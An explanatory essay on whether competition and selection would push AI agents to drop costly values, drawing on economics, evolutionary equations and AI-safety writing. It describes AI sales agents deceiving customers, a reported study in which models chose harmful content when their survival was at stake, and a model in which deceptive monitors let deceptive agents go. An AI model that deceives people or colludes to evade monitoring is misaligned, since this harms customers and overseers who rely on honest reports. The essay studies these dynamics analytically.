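# Why firms and organisms adapt slowly under strong selection, and whether advanced AI agents would too

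## The argument that competition will drive AI agents to equilibrium

Selection happens when some members of a population survive, grow or multiply more than others because of their traits. Biologists use the idea to explain how species change, and economists and sociologists borrowed it to explain which firms last. Several writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. These writers expect agents to compete for money, computing power and customers, and expect this competition to remove every value that puts an agent at a disadvantage, such as honesty that loses a sale or a refusal to take profitable but harmful work.

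Firms and organisms have been under selection for much longer than software has, yet many have not changed in the way it favors. Carroll and Harrison simulated competition among organizations, using models matched to a large body of evidence. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, reports that the simulated populations took a very long time to approach a steady state, and that weaker strategies with an early foothold often survived against stronger ones. Biologists also find populations whose traits are some distance from what selection currently favors. Forecasts about AI agents often leave out this record and describe only the end state. Whether that is sound depends on why firms and organisms adapt slowly, and on whether the same causes would slow software that its owners can copy and rewrite.

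### Selection and two kinds of equilibrium

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ (variation), later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from (heredity), and some variants survive or multiply more than others (differential success). When all three hold, the population shifts toward the traits that help. Neither these conditions nor the Price equation, the standard formula for how the average of a trait changes, refers to genes.

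Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue in *The Firm as an Interactor* that the same principles apply to business. They build on *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982), which likened a firm's routines to genes. A routine spreads when outsiders imitate the behavior it produces and, in time, develop a similar routine. The copy is imperfect because imitators see only the behavior and have to reconstruct whatever produces it. They may also copy things the first firm learned only recently, whereas genes do not pass on what an organism learns.

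Selection pressure is the extent to which a trait changes how much an entity survives, grows or multiplies. It gives the direction in which a population moves, but not how far it goes. The word "equilibrium" has two meanings, which causes confusion about how far the population goes.

Economists use "competitive equilibrium" for a state of prices. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) sets out a version in which every worker and owner follows the best plan that a lifetime budget allows, and supply equals demand for every good at every date. The argument about AI uses the phrase for a state of traits in which no surviving agent in a population could gain resources by adapting further. A market can meet the first definition without meeting the second, since supply can equal demand every day while half the firms waste money.

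### From Alchian to Friedman

The economic version of the argument goes back to Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Textbooks of the time assumed that a firm picks the action that maximizes its profit. Alchian argued that this rule cannot guide a firm under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. For example, if one project has a higher average return than another but also a wider spread of returns, profit maximization doesn't determine which to choose.

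He proposed that economists look at results. Firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning their owners followed. His example is a crowd of travelers who leave Chicago by roads they choose at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still carry traffic. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveler has changed course.

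The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that the rise didn't change how many people the firm employs. Firms that already used less labor per unit of capital now have lower relative costs, so they are more likely to survive. As the other firms go out of business, the average firm comes to use less labor per unit of capital.

Alchian pointed out that a firm can survive just by doing better than its actual rivals, which may all be mediocre. Long survival doesn't prove skill either, since a firm may last a century by luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their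 heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, while defending the use of unrealistic assumptions in economics. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are arranged as if each leaf had worked out where it would get the most sunlight. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he argued that a business will prosper and gain the means to expand if it happens to behave as an informed maximizer of returns would. Otherwise, it will tend to lose resources and can survive only with outside help. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit, regardless of what happens inside them.

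*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* rightly calls Alchian's version much milder than Friedman's. Alchian argues that selection leads to firms that are relatively good, while Friedman argues that it leads to the optimum. The argument about AI needs something close to Friedman's version. If selection only leaves agents that are somewhat better competitors than their rivals, many values that make agents less competitive could survive, provided that the rivals hold them too.

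### What the economists' critics found

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological analogy in 1952. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she objected that it leaves out purpose. Business people are trying to make money, and treating their innovations as chance mutations leaves those innovations unexplained. She also thought that talk of natural selection makes the growth of firms seem inevitable and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She became much friendlier to evolutionary thinking late in life, but her objection still holds, and it applies to AI too. People decide which agents to build. An agent that could see where competition was heading might adapt before it lost anything, or it might try to stop the process.

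Selection is also limited by the supply of variants, as Alchian himself noted. How common a type of behavior becomes depends on the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Selection affects only the second. It can favor only the best of "the various actions actually tried", so if nobody tries the ideal action, competition will not produce it.

Heredity raises a similar problem. Growth spreads good conduct only if the growing firm keeps doing what made it grow. Friedman allowed that a firm's conduct might come from habit, chance or anything else, but a firm that grows because it happened to choose the right action this year has no particular tendency to repeat that action next year.

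Sidney Winter turned such doubts into formal models in his 1964 dissertation. Looking back on that work in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) reports that Friedman's conclusion proved sensitive to several key assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) describes the project as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would leave maximizers. *Competition and Selection* (Winter, 1987) calls the survival argument an "informal auxiliary defence, or crutch" for standard theory.

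Blume and Easley give the most exact test of Friedman's claim among these works. They split it into two parts, that competition drives out firms that do not maximize profit and that the market then settles into the textbook equilibrium. In their main model, firms do not lend to each other. Each owner divides a firm's revenue between consumption and reinvestment, and each firm follows a fixed decision rule, good or bad. Markets clear at every date, even while badly managed firms are still trading.

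The first half of the claim holds in this model under reasonable conditions. Survival depends on the product of two numbers, the firm's return on one more unit of investment and the owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner cares about the next period compared with this one. If this product stays lower for one owner than for another by a steady margin, the first owner's share of all capital shrinks toward zero, so between two equally patient owners, the one whose firm consistently earns more wins.

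But patience can make up for a lower return. In an invented example, an owner with a discount factor of 0.96 and a return of just over 4 percent has a product of 1.00, while an owner with a factor of 0.93 and a return of 6 percent has a product of about 0.99. The less profitable firm outlasts the more profitable one because its owner reinvests more. An AI agent that gave up some income for the sake of its values could likewise survive against rivals that reinvested less. It would still lose to an equally patient rival without such values, if anyone built one.

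The second half of the claim, that the economy reaches the textbook equilibrium, fails. As the better firms grow, they produce more, which moves prices and can change which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley construct cases in which only profit maximizers hold capital in the long run, but output and prices cycle or move chaotically and never settle. When they add a capital market, even the first half becomes doubtful, because in some of their examples investors with mistaken beliefs can grow richer over time and keep funding firms that do not maximize profit.

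Market power can also break the link between survival and profit maximization. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power may do well by spite. It gives up some profit to reduce its profit-maximizing rivals' profits by even more, which improves its position relative to them. This result should not reassure anyone worried about AI, because the trait that survives instead is a willingness to harm others at one's own expense.

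### The argument applied to AI

The economist Robin Hanson was early to apply this kind of reasoning to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* quotes his 2001 conclusion that machine intelligence "has Malthusian implications for population and wages". In a Malthusian economy, the population grows until each member earns barely enough to survive. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future in which minds that spend time on play and enjoyment lose out to minds that only work. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, named the worry "value erosion", a process in which countries, companies or autonomous AIs with bad values spread because they outcompete the rest.

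The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks made this argument most fully in 2023. He argued that AI agents will meet all of Lewontin's conditions because there will be many different agents, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more widely than others. Agents with fewer scruples should then have an advantage. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus others. Hendrycks expected selection to act far faster on AI agents than on animals because AI generations could be very short.

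AI Impacts describes how AI could sharpen competition among ordinary firms. Shoppers today do not have the attention to compare every price exactly, so a company has some room to treat its staff better than it must. If AI tools compared products perfectly, companies might need to offer the lowest price to survive. They would then lose that room, and shoppers would gain quite little. On this account, much present-day decency depends on friction, meaning anything that keeps a population or an agent from reaching what selection favors, or slows it down. However, AI Impacts knows of no destructive competition that has ended in a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and it points out that advanced AI could ease some contests as well as worsen others.

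### The five premises

These writers differ in detail and seldom list their assumptions. The equilibrium argument, in a form that makes the assumptions explicit, runs as follows:

1. Agents that gain more resources grow more, or leave more copies.
2. Variants that sacrifice less for their values exist, or someone can make them.
3. Agents pass on accurately whatever makes them succeed.
4. Each step toward those variants pays, and the agents or their makers can see that it pays.
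5. There is time to get there before conditions change.

These premises are supposed to imply that the surviving agents hold no values that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Other values can survive: an agent that keeps its promises because customers reward reliability loses nothing by it, so selection would not remove the habit.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions in another order. They are enough to show that a population will move in a certain direction, and they are fairly plausible for AI agents, at least to some degree. To show that the population will reach equilibrium, the argument also needs the last two premises, which correspond to Alchian's conditions for trial and error. He held that a firm can find the best position by trial and error only if it can tell success from failure, and only if every step toward that position is an improvement. He compared the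 firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. He thought the evidence was "overwhelmingly unfavorable" to the idea that economic life meets these two conditions. A changing environment makes success even harder to recognize, since a firm cannot compare this year's result with last year's if everything else has changed in the meantime.

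The frictions that slow firms and organisms affect different premises of the argument. Premise 1 weakens wherever growth doesn't track performance, whether because of luck, market power or backers who keep funding a weak performer. A government that supported a national AI company for prestige would also weaken this premise.

One reason to doubt premise 2 is that traits may be linked, meaning that they share a cause and selection on one also changes the other. If the training that makes an agent dependable at work also makes it honest, developers may find it hard to produce a dependable agent that lies when lying would be advantageous. Nearly everyone also builds on the same few models, so the variant that the argument requires may not exist.

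Premise 3 depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that passes to the next generation. Heritability is low among firms because rivals see only part of what a successful firm does. A developer can copy an AI model exactly, but an agent's success may depend heavily on the customers, data and tools around it, which are not copied with the model.

The largest group of obstacles applies to premise 4. A local peak, like the grasshopper's rock, is a design that every small change makes worse, although a better design exists further away. Lock-in is the persistence of a choice because past investment or other people's choices make it expensive or difficult to switch. Verification cost is the money, time or effort needed to find out whether a change, a product or an agent is what it appears to be. When it is high, nobody can easily tell that a step is worthwhile. Structural inertia,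 the tendency of an organization's core features to change more slowly than its environment, is relevant to both this premise and the next.

Premise 5 is about speed. If selection is weak or conditions change quickly, a population's traits lag behind those that selection currently favors. This gap is called adaptive lag, and if conditions keep changing, the population may never close it.

How much a friction weakens the argument depends on which premise it undermines. If only premise 5 fails, the population still moves in the direction these writers fear, and may lose a great deal on the way without ever reaching equilibrium. If premise 2 fails, the movement stops, because selection has no variation to act on. If premise 4 fails, agents can get stuck on a local peak, keeping some values that put them at a competitive disadvantage until somebody finds a way to a higher peak.

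## Which adaptations would erode values

Many of the changes that would take agents to competitive equilibrium are harmless or even welcome. If an agent learns to answer the same questions with half the computing power, it becomes more competitive and nobody loses anything. The equilibrium argument is alarming only if some of the changes are value-eroding adaptations, which make an agent more competitive by giving up something worth caring about.

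A value-eroding adaptation helps an agent survive, or grow or multiply faster, by sacrificing a value, and the agent could not get the same gain while keeping that value. For example, an insurance company whose sales staff are all AI agents might forbid them to deceive customers, so they mention the gaps in a policy even when this will probably lose the sale. If the company grows by 9 percent a year but would grow by 10 percent without the rule, dropping the rule would be a value-eroding adaptation.

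Competition cannot settle the moral question of what is worth caring about. Shleifer (2004) points out in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that some norms, such as the old ban on charging interest, have outlived whatever use they had. Lenders who abandoned that ban became more competitive without eroding anything that most people now value.

### Changes that resemble value erosion

Suppose an update makes the insurer's agents slightly less truthful without increasing sales. This is random value drift. The company has lost something it cares about and gained nothing, so it can restore the old behavior without falling behind its rivals. But if it restores a rule that reduces annual growth by a percentage point, the pressure to drop the rule returns. Distinguishing drift from selection requires a population in which success brings no reward. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*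 (2026) includes one as a control.

AI safety researchers also use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of getting an AI system to pursue the goal its makers intended. The insurer might need more testing, or a slower model, before its agents reliably follow any instruction. Better techniques could eliminate this cost, but the insurer would still lose sales by being honest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who spoke about competition and values in July 2025, separates the two costs for this reason. People might learn to give AI whatever values they like and then find that good values make it less competitive.

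Carlsmith also thinks humans can't compete with AI as workers in the long run, but he sets that question aside. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. AI could likewise do all the work while human values direct it. Losing the work may still matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that handing the functions of society over to AI could erode parts of life worth preserving.

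In a negative-sum race, all the competitors end up worse off, by their own standards, than under some other arrangement open to them. Arms races are the usual example. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In the model, each company shifts resources from safety to speed as more companies enter. A race can consist of value-eroding adaptations, as when every insurer stops mentioning the gaps in its policies because its rivals have stopped. Unlike with other value erosion, all the competitors would welcome a way to reverse it.

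People may also keep their values but stop acting on them. Shleifer assumes that business owners want to behave ethically but, as with other things they buy, choose less ethical conduct when they are poorer. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, prices fall and so do its rivals' incomes. The rivals then become less willing to pay for adult labor, although their moral views haven't changed. Similarly, an insurer that drops its rule in a bad year might bring it back in a good one. The loss is harder to reverse if the company trains the concern for honesty out of its agents, or if owners who never shared that concern take over the market.

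Shleifer expects competition to improve ethical conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people will pay more for ethics as they get richer. This improvement depends on the new wealth reaching people who care about ethics, which would not happen in the Malthusian future that Hanson described.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

If agents could copy any profitable behavior without giving up their values, competition might make them all act alike while still wanting different things. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) discusses this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence, such as money or computing power, that its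 holder can decide how to use later.

The usual illustration compares an agent that wants to make people happy with one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories and protection from attack, so they can behave identically while gathering resources. Their behavior differs only at the end, when one of them builds paperclips. If the assumption holds, behavior can reach equilibrium without eroding the agents' values.

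The mathematical argument behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a symmetric unit-sum game, all players have the same options and divide a fixed prize. Suppose 99 of 100 players have good values and the last one doesn't. If each of the 99 uses the last player's strategy, by symmetry everyone expects an equal share, so the players with good values together expect 99 percent of the prize.

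A minority has no such guarantee, as Taylor also shows. In one game, each player picks one of a thousand doors, and those who pick the most popular door split the prize equally. A majority can secretly agree on a door chosen at random. Each outsider then has one chance in a thousand of finding it, and on average the majority takes at least 99.9 percent of the prize. The outsiders cannot copy the winning strategy because they cannot see it. Strategy stealing therefore protects values much better when most of the players already hold them.

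Christiano accepts that an AI might care more about the distant future than people do. He thinks this could give it a one-time advantage in influencing that future but wouldn't change the basic dynamics. A recurring handicap is far more serious than a one-time loss. If the insurer and a rival started with equal capital, and the insurer lost a tenth of its capital once but then grew as fast as the rival, it would keep about 47 percent of their combined capital indefinitely. If it instead lost nothing at the start but grew by 9 percent a year while the rival grew by 10, its share would fall to about 29 percent after a century and about 1 percent after five.

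In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, objected that people may be unable to copy strategies they don't understand. An AI that defers to its users will also repeat their mistakes, which an AI that doesn't defer to them can exploit. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy themselves. They could give a capable AI a goal as broad as gaining influence they can use later to get what they want, and let it work out how. His reply assumes that the AI understands what its users would want on reflection. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

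How much the assumption helps the insurer depends on what its owners value. If they care about funding hospitals, they can copy a ruthless rival's methods and spend the same profits on hospitals. But the rule against deceiving customers restricts the methods themselves, so the company can't copy a rival's deception without giving up the value it was trying to protect.

### Where strategy stealing fails

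Carlsmith lists moral constraints on means, like the insurer's rule, among the failures. A related problem arises when the most competitive strategy causes suffering or tyranny, because an agent that cares about preventing those things loses something it values by using the strategy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives blackmail as an example. A group that values human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy many of them, so better tools for blackmail would mostly help callous groups.

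Agents with good values may also have people to protect. Humans need food, land and safety, and an enemy can attack them to get at the agents who care about them. Mohseni (2026) models part of this burden, the resources left to humans, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In this mathematical model of selection among AI variants, aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants keep everything. Variants grow in proportion to what they keep, so the aligned share of the population shrinks unless something penalizes misaligned variants.

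Keeping values stable costs money too, because the insurer has to check that each new version of its agents is still honest. A rival that doesn't care what its future agents value can release new versions immediately. For similar reasons, agents that rarely stop to reflect, even if they make mistakes by their own standards, may outcompete careful ones. Carlsmith adds that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

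He considers the hardest case to be locust-like agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn everything in one galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Even a paperclip maximizer would consider this a waste, since it wants the material for paperclips. Any agent that wants resources for some other purpose has the same problem, because it would have to burn the resources it wants to save in order to keep up with the locust-like agents.

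Carlsmith acknowledges that his example is weaker because he is free to choose the rival. We should expect some possible set of values to have an advantage over good ones, so describing one doesn't show that anyone will build an agent with those values. A rule against lying also doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage if its rivals keep the same rule. But competition might produce locusts even if nobody builds one at the start. If agents that value growth a little more for its own sake grow a little faster, each generation could be slightly more locust-like than the last.

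Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit one another, and any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful that love or beauty would survive, and thinks a world of completely unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad.

### Agreements and locusts

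Participants in a race can all gain by stopping together. They need a way to catch cheats, which may be difficult, but none of them has to act against its own goals. If every insurer dislikes hiding the gaps in its policies, they can all support a law that requires disclosure. Once everyone obeys it, disclosing the gaps no longer puts any insurer at a disadvantage. The paperclip maximizer could accept a similar deal to expand more slowly and waste less.

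Locusts have nothing to gain from that deal, since rapid expansion is what they want. The others would have to keep locusts from arising, or at least from becoming powerful. Threats may still work without a shared interest. An insurer that cares only about growth will disclose the gaps if the penalty for hiding them would reduce its growth by more than deception increases it. But somebody has to be strong enough to impose the penalty, and Shleifer expects governments to struggle against practices that cut costs, particularly where their enforcement powers are limited.

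Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over this kind of competition, and that frightens him. An authority that could suppress every dangerous set of values could also become a tyranny or end growth and learning.

### How competition could produce good values

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged the idea that competition destroys values. He pointed out that human kindness and loyalty evolved under severe competition. People who cooperate are stronger than people who fight one another, and anger at cheats helps keep cooperation going. He expects societies of AI agents to face similar problems and perhaps arrive at similar values.

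Millidge also doubts that values are safer when competition is weak. He thinks traits released from selection mostly drift at random and seldom toward kindness. AI Impacts suggested nearly the opposite, that friction gives companies room to be decent. This fits Shleifer's argument that moral pressure works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike. The views of Millidge and AI Impacts are compatible if they apply to different timescales. Owners who already care about their workers can use spare profits to treat them well, but over many generations spare profits may do little to create or maintain that concern.

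Even very harsh competition doesn't always leave a single winner. Plankton compete for sunlight in an ocean that offers few separate places to live, yet no species has displaced the rest. Millidge attributes this partly to organisms' limited energy, which forces them to specialize, and to the opportunities each new species creates for others. Millidge also points to frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's advantage depends on how common it is. As one type spreads, its rivals gain more by specializing against it. Its advantage shrinks and rarer types do better, so several types can coexist.

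Honest and deceptive insurers could coexist for this reason. When deception is rare, customers are trusting and deception is profitable. As it spreads, they grow suspicious and prefer insurers that can show they are honest. Suppose the advantage of deceiving is 3 points of growth when almost nobody does it, and shrinks by 1 point for every 10 percent of the market that deceives. Deception then stops spreading at 30 percent of the market, and both kinds of insurer survive without a regulator. Thanassoulis (2022) reaches a somewhat similar result in a model where markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches.

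Good values can also become harder to sustain as they become rarer. In Mohseni's model, misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources lost, is smaller than the fraction of resources that aligned variants give up. Suppose that the honest insurance agents give up 1 percent of their resources a year, while monitors catch a fifth of the deceptive agents and take a tenth of their resources. The expected penalty is 2 percent, so deception doesn't spread. But if the monitors come from the same population and deceptive monitors let cheats go, detection falls as deception becomes more common. Once half the agents are deceptive, monitors catch only a tenth of the cheats and the expected penalty falls to 1 percent. Above that share, deception keeps spreading. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population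 they watch.

### Whether AI agents would meet Millidge's conditions

Millidge argues that competition can produce good values under certain conditions. These include agents having comparable power, dealing with one another repeatedly, remembering who cheated and having limited computing power.

Comparable power matters because a group can restrain a cheat only if it is stronger than the cheat. A group can meet this condition even when the cheat is stronger than any one member, because the members together may be much stronger. The condition might well hold among AI agents, especially if many of them run on the same few models, but it may not hold between humans and AI agents. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only while it needs what they supply or they can harm it enough. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage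 decline as AI becomes more capable.

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion, a structure descended from a once independent partner, after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. Similarly, if AI agents no longer needed people, they might keep their promises to one another but have no reason to keep promises to people.

Repeated dealings and reputation look easier for AI agents to establish, because they could keep perfect records of every past transaction. But an operator could escape a bad reputation by shutting down the agent and starting an identical copy under a new name. The insurer's honesty would be worth more if customers could trace each agent to a company that cannot change its name so easily.

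It also matters whether anyone has a reason to report the cheating. Shleifer notes that bribes to reduce a tax bill spread easily because the official and the briber both gain, so neither goes to the police. A deceived insurance customer has good reason to complain, though perhaps only years later, when the company refuses a claim.

Honesty can even become an advantage if others can recognize it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) models how a conscience might benefit the person who has it. Someone known to blush when lying will sometimes suffer for it, but will also win the trust of partners who would avoid a better liar. If the insurer could prove to customers that its agents do not deceive them, the rule might bring in more sales than it loses, and selection would then favor keeping it.

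AI progress seems most likely to undermine the condition about limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out the consequences of each theft, and Millidge regards many values as shortcuts of this kind. An agent that could reliably predict which lies would go undetected would have less use for a rule against lying. It might still cooperate nearly all the time, but only after calculating that cooperating would benefit it.

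Critics of the talk replied that even agents of modest intelligence abandon a habit as soon as it stops being useful, much as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. Current models also depart from their stated values under pressure. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports that all the models tested chose harmful content more often when their economic survival was at stake. If the insurer's agents are honest only because honesty is usually profitable, they will deceive a customer who is unlikely to find out. Agents that value honesty for its own sake would tell that customer the truth, and the insurer would lose some sales to rivals whose agents did not.

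## How fast selection can change a population

An insurer that grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals because it is honest steadily loses market share, but it can remain a serious competitor for a century. Describing selection as "strong" is therefore not very informative without numbers. The speed of change depends on how much success varies with the trait, how much the trait itself varies, and how well successors inherit it. Two equations from biology separate these quantities.

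### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, found a formula for the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a member's trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average. Relative fitness, w, is a member's growth or number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In the second term, Δz is the difference in trait value between a member and its successors, and E is the average over the population. This transmission term covers every change between parents and successors, regardless of which members multiplied most.

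Suppose two insurers each have 100 sales agents. Company A's agents mention the gaps in a policy to 80 percent of customers and company B's to 40 percent, so the average is 60 percent. Over a year, A loses business and cuts back to 90 agents while B expands to 110, so their relative fitnesses are 0.9 and 1.1. If no agent changes its behavior, the average falls to 58 percent, and the selection term is −2 percentage points. Now suppose that a regulator complains and both companies retrain their agents, which raises each company's rate by 3 percentage points. The transmission term is +3 and the average ends at 61 percent, so the agents have become more honest overall even though selection favored dishonesty.

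Price also showed that the selection term equals a slope, the change in relative fitness for each extra point of the trait, multiplied by the variance, a measure of how widely the trait is spread. Here that is −0.005 times 400, or −2. If the companies had informed 62 and 58 percent of their customers, with the same slope, the variance would have been 4 and the drop only 0.02 points, a hundredth of the effect from a tenth of the spread. Competition among agents that run on the same model and behave almost identically would therefore change their average behavior very slowly, even if honesty put an agent at a large disadvantage.

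The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing on its own. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. The equation is useful for the equilibrium argument because it separates two ways a population can lose a value. The agents or companies that hold the value can become a smaller share of the population, or they can keep their share but give up the value.

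The transmission term may be large for AI systems that design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population in which AIs write the next generation of programs and people decide how much computing power each program gets. A successor may be very different from its parent and may be worse, so average fitness can fall from one generation to the next, even to zero, although selection always favors the fitter programs. Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of successors like itself. Premise 3 of the equilibrium argument makes a similar assumption, that inheritance is accurate.

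### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a simpler formula that puts inheritance into a single number:

R = h²S

In the formula R = h²S, the selection differential S is the difference between the average trait of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole herd or flock. It is the same quantity as Price's covariance term, which *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* also calls the selection differential. The response R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and the heritability h² lies between 0 and 1. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* gives a version of the Price equation that pairs each parent's fitness with the average trait of its offspring. The formula follows from this version if offspring inherit a fixed fraction, h², of their parents' difference from the average and nothing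 else shifts the trait.

For example, a farmer whose chickens average 2,000 grams might breed only from birds that average 2,200, so S is 200 grams. If h² is 0.3, the next generation averages 2,060 grams, because most of the parents' extra weight came from better feeding and other causes that their chicks do not inherit. When several traits are under selection at once, the formula needs extra terms, because choosing parents for one trait can change another.

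The formula applies to firms if people who leave a successful company found new ones that partly resemble it. If these parent companies score 2 points below the average company on honesty, and the new companies inherit only a tenth of that difference, average honesty falls by 0.2 points in one round. An exact copy of an AI model keeps nearly all the traits stored in the model, so the same selection among AI models would lower average honesty by almost 2 points.

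### How long it takes to remove a costly value

Suppose that agents holding some value leave a fraction s fewer copies per generation than agents without it, and that copies inherit the value perfectly. In the standard model that Harris reviews, each type's new share equals its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. The average cancels when we divide the holders' share by everyone else's to get their odds. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds by 1 − s, which is very close to e^(−s) when s is small.

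For a handicapped type to shrink from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent, its odds must fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes about 9.2/s generations, where s is the handicap. That is about 920 generations for a handicap of 1 percent and about 92 for a handicap of 10 percent, or 87 without the approximation.

The holders are still half of the population after the first 460 of those 920 generations. Their share takes roughly another 460 generations to fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and in this model it never reaches zero. The calculation also assumes the rivals start at 1 percent of the population. If a single agent in a million lacks the value at first, its descendants need about 920 generations to reach that 1 percent.

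Agents can copy themselves in minutes, but this speeds up selection only if the handicap applies to each copy. If a developer runs thousands of variants, counts their sales every evening and copies them overnight in proportion, a value that lowers sales by 1 percent also lowers the number of copies by 1 percent every day. It nearly disappears after 920 generations, which take two and a half years. But agents that must earn the money for their chips, or wait for customers, multiply only as fast as their income allows. If a value slows that growth by 1 percent a year, an agent that copies itself daily has a handicap of only 1/365 of a percent per copy. Selection then needs 365 times as many generations, so it takes as long as it would if the agent copied itself once a year.

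| Handicap | One generation a year | One generation a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent per copy | 920 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 percent per year | 920 years | 920 years |

The honest insurer's handicap applies each year, and companies like it would take about a thousand years to shrink from 99 percent of the market to 1 percent. No market keeps the same costs and customers for that long. If the rule against deception instead halved the honest companies' size relative to their rivals every year, the same fall would take about 13 years. The owners could also drop the rule and retrain every agent within a week. That change would belong to the transmission term in Price's equation, and the time selection takes to remove honest companies doesn't limit how fast it can happen.

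### Yudkowsky's case that corporations barely evolve

Perry Metzger wrote that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and he expected natural selection to continue indefinitely. His claim is very close to the equilibrium argument. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation to argue against it, replying that the important question is how much selection there is.

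Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new ones, but much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied into the new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection that happened more than four generations ago has left no trace, so its effects cannot build up. DNA, by contrast, copies each of its letters with only about one error in a hundred million per generation. A gene with a 3 percent advantage can therefore last the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for it to spread, and later genes can build on it. (The removal formula gives the same figure for a gene that starts as one copy in 100,000 and ends as all but one.) Even with that advantage, a single new mutation has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading, because most are lost by chance.

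He estimates that corporations would have had at most ten generations, even if they copied themselves perfectly. If firms with a trait left 10 percent fewer successors than other firms in each generation, the trait would fall from 99 percent of firms to about 97 percent after ten generations. For it to fall to 1 percent in that time, firms with the trait would have to leave only about 40 percent as many successors as other firms in each generation.

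Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are better than average. He compares firms to stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are missing from the night sky, but long-lived stars do not pass their longevity on to new ones. The complex features of firms come mainly from the people who design them, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a little information to those designs.

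He extended the argument to tiny machines that copy themselves. If their building instructions were encrypted so that any single error scrambled the whole, there would be almost no heritable variation to select. The machines would also use up their material after a few generations, and selection could then continue only if machines kept dying to make room for new ones. The second point also applies to AI agents. Thirty doublings multiply a population about a billionfold. If 99 percent of the agents hold a value at the start, and holding it reduces their numbers by 1 percent per doubling relative to the other agents, 98.7 percent still hold it after thirty doublings. After that, the speed of selection depends on how often somebody shuts agents down and gives their computing power to better performers.

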